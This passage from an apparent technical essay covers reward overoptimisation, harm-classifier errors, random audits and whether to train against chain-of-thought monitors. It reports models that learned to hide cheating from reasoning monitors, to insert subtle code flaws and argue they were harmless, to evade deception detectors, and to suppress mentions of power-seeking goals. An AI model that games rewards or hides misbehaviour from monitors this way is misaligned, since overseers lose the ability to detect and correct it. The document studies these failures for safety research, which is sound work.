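| Benign | Quality approaches its maximum, but the correlation falls to zero | Normal quality and error, with quality varying more |
| Weak | Expected quality stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed quality with an independent, heavy-tailed error |
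| Strong | Quality falls to its minimum | A heavy-tailed error that is largest when quality is low |

In the benign case, the two questions about Goodhart's law have opposite answers. Maximising the score still produces the property, but the score no longer distinguishes between the highest-scoring policies or responses.

For normal variables, let $c$ be the covariance between quality and error. Each extra point of score then brings

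$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)+c}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)+2c}$$

points of quality. With equal variances this is one half whatever $c$ is, unless the two cancel exactly. But suppose the error has four times the variance of quality and a correlation of −0.8 with it. With $\operatorname{Var}(V)=1$, the covariance is −1.6 and the fraction is $-0.6/1.8$, so each point of score costs a third of a point of quality. Light tails alone are therefore not enough for safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this possibility by assuming that quality varies more than the error does.

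In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur on low-quality responses. Quality averages 1 over all responses, but about 0.0001 among those scoring above 100 when the error's tail probability falls like $1/t^2$, and about 0.000001 when it falls like $1/t^3$. The lighter tail lowers quality more here because of how the error depends on quality. A developer therefore has to know how heavy the error's tail is, how much the error varies compared with quality, and whether the largest errors belong to the worst responses.

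A harm classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot have heavy tails unless the developer converts the score to log-odds, which have no limit. The errors also cannot be independent of harm. If the true probability of harm is $p$, the classifier can understate it by at most $p$. An understatement of 0.9 is possible only for a response that is at least 90% likely to be harmful, so the errors that raise a policy's reward most all occur on responses that are likely to be harmful.

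### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how far a developer can optimise against a learned reward before true quality falls. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

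One method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold scores followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Under the first curve, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

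If the proxy's error were independent and normal, quality would always rise with the score, so such error cannot explain a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's fitting data. For example, longer answers might be better over the range of lengths in that data, so the proxy learns to give them higher scores and continues to do so at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

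A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covered only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they can't reveal mistakes in what human labellers reward.

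*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, such as DPO, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a rule for the effect of more preference data, for which the 2022 experiments had found no clean rule.

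Their model treats optimisation as choosing the best of many normally distributed responses. The best of $N$ draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average, so each further improvement requires a much longer search. If $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the probability that a given response is relevant to a new prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

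$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward. A developer who allows more divergence than the data can support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more data helps very slowly. When the data is the limit, squaring the number of relevant comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to four billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, but $\sqrt M$ and $M$ fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. The rule therefore still has to be tested in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to write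 responses that the reference model would almost never produce.

### Causes and symptoms of harm

People who face an automated decision also change what it measures. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues described this as a game called strategic classification. For instance, a lender publishes a rule for approving loans, and applicants alter their features if approval is worth more to them than the change costs. In this model the alterations don't affect whether an applicant will repay, so they are all gaming. The lender can respond by raising the cutoff, as with the approval gate for coding agents.

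Some changes, such as finding a better job, do make a loan applicant more likely to repay. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Hardt argued in 2020 that rewarding a feature produces improvement if the feature causes the good outcome, and gaming if it is only a symptom. They proved that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome. A classifier's accuracy on past data does not show which features are causes, because a symptom can predict the outcome as well as a cause does until people start to manipulate it.

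Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied a student who can raise a grade by studying or by cheating. If cheating produces equally good work for less effort, no grading rule that rewards better work will make the student study. If any such rule does work, so does a suitable weighted sum of the grades. When cheating takes less effort, the remedy is therefore to measure something that cheating cannot produce, since a different formula for the same grades would not help.

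Usable instructions for causing damage make a response to a dangerous request harmful. Models often apologise when they refuse, so an apology is a sign that a response is harmless. Suppose a classifier is trained only on refusals that have an apology and no instructions, and harmful answers that have instructions and no apology. It could fit this data perfectly, with a safety score of 1 for every refusal and 0 for every harmful answer, by looking only for instructions, looking only for an apology, or giving each feature half the weight.

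In this example, the policy's total reward, shown in the table, is the safety score plus a usefulness score. The usefulness score is 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for safe advice and 0.7 for the instructions the user asked for.

| Response | Classifier looks for instructions | Equal weights | Classifier looks for an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an apology | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe advice | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
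| Safe advice with an apology | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Harmful instructions with an apology | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The first classifier gives its highest score to safe advice, and the third to harmful instructions with an apology. With equal weights, a safe response scores highest, but harmful instructions with an apology still score above a refusal, so a policy that has not yet produced safe advice would learn to give harmful instructions with an apology. The third classifier also scores plain safe advice below a refusal, which encourages over-refusal, so one spurious feature can cause both kinds of mistake.

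*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that several widely used harm classifiers make this error, treating the wording of a refusal as evidence of safety, and that classifiers trained on more varied safe responses rely on that wording much less. In the example, correctly labelled harmful answers that contain an apology would immediately distinguish the three classifiers.

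Harm classifiers have one advantage over lenders, because much of what determines whether an applicant will repay is hidden from the lender. The instructions that make a response harmful are in the text itself, so a classifier given the whole request and response can in principle base its score on the causes of harm. This is less true when the harm depends on who is asking, or when the user divides a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests.

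### Limited optimisation

The theorems about extreme scores may seem too pessimistic, since developers stop training long before a score reaches its limit. There is a good mathematical reason for this objection. Take the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\lambda U}$, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. Differentiating its expected quality gives

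$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[V]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(V,U).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the covariance is taken over the reference model's own responses. A little optimisation therefore improves quality whenever the score and quality are positively correlated on those responses, even if the score is badly wrong about unusual text. Quality keeps rising with further optimisation and peaks when the covariance under the current policy reaches zero.

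In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result they call "Goldilocks' Law". They study an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises an imperfect reward for outcomes, such as a coding agent that lowers an electricity grid's recorded outages by loosening its safety cutoffs. Under their assumptions, such an agent does worse than one that acts without any information, unless the reward conveys an enormous amount about what its designer wants. However little the reward conveys, though, some combination of reward and limit on optimisation does better than acting without information, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good. The finding that full maximisation does worse relies on a strong assumption, that the value of one outcome implies nothing about the value of others, or at least nothing about those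 outside its own group. This assumption does not hold for a harm classifier that generalises at all from its examples.

Limiting optimisation can bring real gains from an imperfect score, but KL divergence is a crude way to set the limit. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They also note that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour with little divergence.

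A policy can become over-refusing while staying close to the original model in KL divergence. If the original Qwen3-4B refused each test prompt 12.9% of the time, a policy that always refused, with the same wording as the original's refusals, would have a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.129$, or about 2.05. Choosing the best of 20 responses gives about the same divergence, and most people would consider that mild optimisation. A KL limit strict enough to prevent constant refusal would also prevent many useful changes.

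Optimisation is not always limited in practice either. Kim and Kumar used a KL coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, if one response's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 22,000. Training may stop well short of this policy, but then the limited number of training steps protects the developer, and the penalty does very little.

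In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default unless someone can describe the gap between the reward and the intended goal mathematically. They are right that the breaking point can't be located in advance for a new classifier and a new policy, because the relevant covariance is over responses the policy has not yet written. But the theorems don't establish that the strong form is the plausible default. Not knowing which kind of error a score has isn't evidence that it has the worst kind, and optimising against the reward models tested so far improved true quality over a considerable range before reducing it.

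A developer can also look for the peak during training by having people label a sample of the current policy's responses, and stop when higher scores no longer go with better labels. The sample must be large enough to contain the rare failures that matter. Stopping at that point does not make the classifier more accurate, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out about weaker optimisation in general. If the score rewards an apology instead of the absence of dangerous instructions, a policy trained in a shorter run still learns to apologise instead of leaving out the instructions, though less strongly.

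## Testing and repairing a measurement after training

A developer who has trained a policy against a detector can test the detector by having people label a random sample of the policy's new answers. Labels from before training aren't enough, because they describe answers the policy may no longer write. The sample must also include answers the detector passed as safe, because reviewers who see only flagged answers can find false alarms but not misses. Nearly all the lies of Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive policy scored below the cutoff.

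With these labels, the developer can check ranking, threshold and calibration separately, and each failure needs a different repair. If the AUROC hasn't dropped but the old cutoff misses too many harmful answers, the developer only needs a new cutoff. If the scores no longer match the frequency of harm, the developer can replace each score with the frequency of harm observed among answers with that score. But if harmful answers no longer tend to score higher than harmless ones, the developer needs a new detector, because rescaling the scores can't help.

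### How many labels a check needs

Suppose a detector caught 80% of harmful answers before training, and the developer wants to notice a fall of five percentage points, to 75%. Allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fall. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the number of harmful answers needed is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\,\big(\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}\big)}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 750 .$$

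If only 2% of the policy's answers are harmful, reviewers have to label about 37,500 random answers to find 750 harmful ones. If the 80% figure was itself estimated from a sample, the developer needs about 1,500 harmful answers from before training and another 1,500 from after.

Checking average calibration takes far fewer labels, since every answer counts. If the scores imply that 10% of answers are harmful, about 470 random labels are enough to notice that the true share is 15%. (The 2,400 outcomes given earlier for detecting a five-point inflation of confidence are enough whatever the underlying probabilities are.)

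Even a careful reviewer may be unable to label a response as deceptive or not. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on why these classifiers are hard to evaluate, points out that the same wrong answer may be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. The correct label depends on what the model knew, which the transcript may not show. Some cases are clearer, such as when an agent tampers with the program that scores its work and can later report that this broke the rules.

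### Measurements that training never used

A second detector that was not used in training is much cheaper than human labels, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 80 of 100 harmful answers before training. If their mistakes are independent, B catches 16 of the 20 that A misses. If B was fitted on similar data, it might catch only 2 of those 20. Once a policy has been trained against A until only the kinds of harm that A misses remain, the independent B still catches 80% of harmful answers, while the similar B catches 10%. A developer should therefore measure, before training, how often B catches what A misses.

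The developer also has to make sure that training left the second measurement alone. Several companies monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have noticed. The chance that all 100 would look normal is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, and an inspection of 100 would miss that at least 99% of the time. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes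 only the reasoning in some episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake, and investigated whether the reasoning was still worth monitoring. Its tests showed no clear effect of the reasoning on the rewards, and its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts this as moderately strong evidence but describes a scenario that the evidence can't exclude. The affected grader, a model that helps set the reward, scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader marked down only the episodes with such mentions. GPT-5.4 Thinking could learn to stop mentioning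 these goals while the rest of its reasoning, and hence the monitorability score, stayed the same.

The difficulty is statistical power. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out a 1% rate of disagreement caused by the reasoning, and a large training run might amplify an effect that small into a real change in behaviour. Redwood put the chance that the model had learned to suppress such statements at perhaps 3%, and considered most of its initial concern answered. A developer who reports that a measurement did not change should therefore also report the smallest change the test could have detected.

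### Correcting the reward with random audits

Random labels can also repair a reward during training. Let $s$ be the detector's harm score for an output, and let $y$ be the true label, 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. The developer has each output checked with probability $a$ and penalises the policy by

$$s+\frac{z}{a}\,(y-s),$$

where $z$ is 1 if a reviewer checked the output and 0 otherwise. Since $z$ is 1 with probability $a$, the expected penalty is $s+(y-s)=y$. The policy can't lower it by finding outputs that the detector misjudges.

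The table shows how this works when reviewers check 5% of outputs.

| Output | Penalty if unchecked | Penalty if checked | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, scored 0.02 | 0.02 | 19.62 | 1 |
| Harmless, scored 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Harmless, scored 0.9 | 0.9 | −17.1 | 0 |

The correction adds noise. For a given output, the variance of the penalty is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\,(y-s)^2,$$

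which is $19\,(y-s)^2$ at $a=0.05$. Averaged over outputs, $(y-s)^2$ is the detector's Brier score. If that is 0.05, the audits add a variance of 0.95 per output. When 10% of outputs are harmful, the true labels themselves have a variance of only 0.09. Averaging over 1,000 outputs reduces the standard error due to the audits to about 0.03.

Without a detector, $s$ is zero and the penalty is $y/a$ for checked outputs and zero for the rest. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each checked output stands in for $1/a$ outputs, here 20. Yiling Chen and colleagues used the same weighting to score forecasts that influence which action a decision maker takes. With 10% of outputs harmful, weighting without a detector adds a variance of 1.9, twice as much as with the detector. A good detector therefore reduces the noise, and a bad one increases it without changing the expected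 penalty. But the noise grows as training shifts the policy toward outputs that the detector scores wrongly. If every output were harmful and the detector scored each one 0.02, the added variance would be about 18.

The same correction works for measurement. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) starts with a model's predictions for a large set of cases and uses a small set of true labels to estimate and remove the error they introduce. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the predictions. For the average rate of harm, it is

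$$\lambda\,\bar s_{\text{unlabelled}}+\big(\bar y-\lambda\,\bar s\big)_{\text{labelled}},$$

where a bar denotes an average. This is correct on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the detector is biased. At $\lambda=0$ it uses the labels alone.

If unlabelled outputs are plentiful and $\lambda$ is well chosen, the number of labels needed is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and label on the trained policy's outputs. Checking the rate of harm then takes about 240 labels instead of 470 at a correlation of 0.7, and about 430 at 0.3. A developer who plans with the correlation from before training may collect too few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning sample sizes and warns that treating predictions as true labels also leads to samples that are too small.

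A weak detector can make the estimate worse than using labels alone, because the developer has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data, the predictions help only if the correlation is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. With 50 labels, the minimum is about 0.14.

### When the audit correction fails

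The labels have to be right, because a policy can still exploit harms that reviewers miss. The expected penalty for a kind of harm is 0.9 if reviewers miss a tenth of cases, and zero if they never notice it.

The policy also must not be able to predict the audits. If reviewers check only answers in English, a harmful answer in another language that the detector scores 0.02 still receives a penalty of only 0.02. The chance of an audit may differ between outputs, so a developer might check borderline outputs more often, but it must never be zero, and the developer must divide by the actual chance for each output. Giving low-scoring outputs a very small chance is risky, since a policy moves towards those outputs when it exploits the detector.

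The detector's score for an answer must not depend on the audit label used to correct it. If the developer fits the detector on a batch of audited answers and then uses the same labels to correct that batch's penalties, the detector will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

Many training algorithms limit extreme rewards, which undoes much of the correction. With a cap of 5 on the penalty, the harmful output in the table has an expected penalty of 0.27 instead of 1. Without a cap, the expected reward is correct from the start, but a short run may never include an audit of a rare harmful answer. If a policy writes such an answer once in 10,000 outputs and reviewers check 5% of outputs, they will see it about once in 200,000 outputs. Until they do, every update rewards the answer as if it were nearly harmless.

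### Refitting the detector during training

Refitting the detector on the new labels corrects its score for every similar output, including unchecked ones. This helps most when the policy finds one exploit at a time and the detector learns to recognise it from similar examples.

However, an exploit can spread before the developer refits the detector. Suppose an exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 answers and its odds double with every update. After 10 updates, it makes up about 9% of answers, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 46 examples for refitting. A developer who refits every 10 updates can stop the exploit early, but must label 15,000 answers over 300 updates. If the developer refits only every 20 updates, the exploit will make up 99% of answers by the first refit.

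Hudson (2025), in *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals*, describes this as a race between a reward model that learns to penalise bad behaviour and a policy that learns to avoid being caught. In the ordinary set-up that Hudson analyses, the reward model learns only from behaviour that a monitor catches, so behaviour that escapes the monitor can continue to be rewarded. Random audits reduce the problem because they can label answers that the monitor did not flag. Hudson's own remedy is to change the policy's reward so that tricking the monitor brings no extra reward. The monitor should then keep catching bad behaviour for the reward model to learn from. Both the analysis and the remedy are conceptual, and Hudson reports no experiment testing them.

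Refitting also uses up labels and detectors that the developer might want for testing. Labels used in a refit can't give an unbiased test of the refitted detector, and each new detector is itself used in training. Repeated refitting could also make activations unreadable to new probes, though new probes have mostly worked so far.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Developers can also train the model so that a measurement of it becomes more accurate. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) did this for forecasts of rare failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse, a test with a million prompts will probably include none of these prompts, but ten billion prompts after release will include about a hundred.

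Jones and colleagues had proposed in 2025 to extrapolate from near misses. They give each test prompt a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the bad response, and assume that among the highest scores

$$\log(\text{share of prompts scoring above }\psi)\approx c\,\psi+d$$

for some constants $c$ and $d$. Suppose 1 in 100 prompts scores above −2.5 and 1 in 1,000 scores above −2. Each further factor of ten in rarity then adds 0.5, so 1 in a million should score above −0.5. The corresponding probabilities of a bad response are about 0.0005%, 0.06% and 19%.

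The forecast fails if the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, and it can also fail if the highest scores don't lie on a straight line. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, described the forecast as typically over-predicting, which errs on the side of safety. But on real user prompts marked as toxic, for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested, the forecast under-predicted the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. No forecaster can predict how a model handles rare prompts if its behaviour on common ones carries little information about them, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead.

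Each training step randomly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, and uses the squared error of the forecast as the loss. When the forecast is too high, the policy can lower this loss by becoming as dangerous as forecast. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the bad response rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore applies each score's part of the gradient only if doing so would lower that score.

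In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while directly training the model to leak less reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, even a very inaccurate forecast would do no harm, so the factor of 60 overstates the practical benefit. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for a high score. Calibrating the forecasts as well raised the factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

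The toxic prompts are a more realistic test. For these, Schwarzer and Niekum used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 overall and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. In earlier runs on these prompts, the main method had ruined the model's replies because the KL penalty applied at the wrong point in the text.

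The forecast is compared with the model's actual scores on the deployment set, so the policy can't lower the loss by making the forecast wrong on those prompts. But the scores can stop measuring what they were meant to measure. The password score covers only the first token of the reply (a token is a word or part of a word), so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, in 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none. Forecasting methods not used in training also became much more accurate. The training method requires scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum tried it only on models with up to eight billion parameters.

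### Which measurements to train on

The strongest argument for keeping monitors out of training is that a test stays informative when developers use it to reject models, but may not when they train against it. Matt MacDermott gives an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, 9% of runs produce an aligned model that passes and 9% produce a misaligned one that passes, so half the accepted models are aligned. Suppose also that any misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer trains against the test, training will probably make that change, and only 10% of accepted models will be aligned.

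Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) takes this position on chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability tools. It draws on an OpenAI experiment in which a coding model was penalised when its reasoning revealed cheating, and learned to cheat without revealing it there. One objection is that the monitor checked only the model's reasoning and not its actions, so the model could easily avoid the penalty by hiding its intent.

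*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, defends training on a test when the improvement in behaviour is larger than the loss of information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model which passes is aligned are

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}.$$

In MacDermott's example, the odds that an accepted model is aligned are $\tfrac19\times9=1$ without training on the test, which is a probability of 50%. Suppose that training on the test makes every model pass, so the second factor falls to 1, but also raises the share of aligned models to 60%. Then 60% of accepted models are aligned. If the share rises only to 30%, training on the test gives a worse result than rejecting the models that fail it. Rejection requires more training runs, however, since only 18% of models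 pass and the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that does. The runs may also share a flaw, so that they all fail or all pass wrongly.

The formula is right, but a developer can't observe the share of aligned models. To find out whether it rose to 60% or 30%, the developer needs another test that training has not spoiled. Giving up one measurement is therefore reasonable only if another still works.

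That favours training on some measurements and holding others back, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends. Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all alignment training already rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion. A ban on using activations would therefore need evidence that they are different. The post also cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model learned to argue that the flaws were harmless. When the model faced both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed. This suggests that different monitors can be hard to evade together, at least for a model much weaker than current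 ones.

Critics of this compromise doubt that developers will check whether the monitors they hold back still work. In the discussion of Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen predicted that companies would adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide misbehaviour. Nanda replied that one tool may fail while others still work, and that nobody has established that interpretability is reliable enough to serve as a final test. Researchers could settle both claims with experiments, for instance by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse several others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

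OpenAI has recommended against strong optimisation of the chain of thought, and has built a system that scans training runs for accidental grading of it. Its deliberative alignment method trains models to imitate reasoning about safety rules, but the judge did not see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of internal monitoring, from activation probes to human responders, and discusses how to avoid giving agents a reason to evade it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. According to Redwood, Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its risk assessment for Mythos, so keeping it out of the reward was not a top priority.

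Keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. Redwood notes that rewards for final answers can also change how a model reasons, and that models trained on earlier models' outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring only actions and outputs works far less well than monitoring chains of thought.
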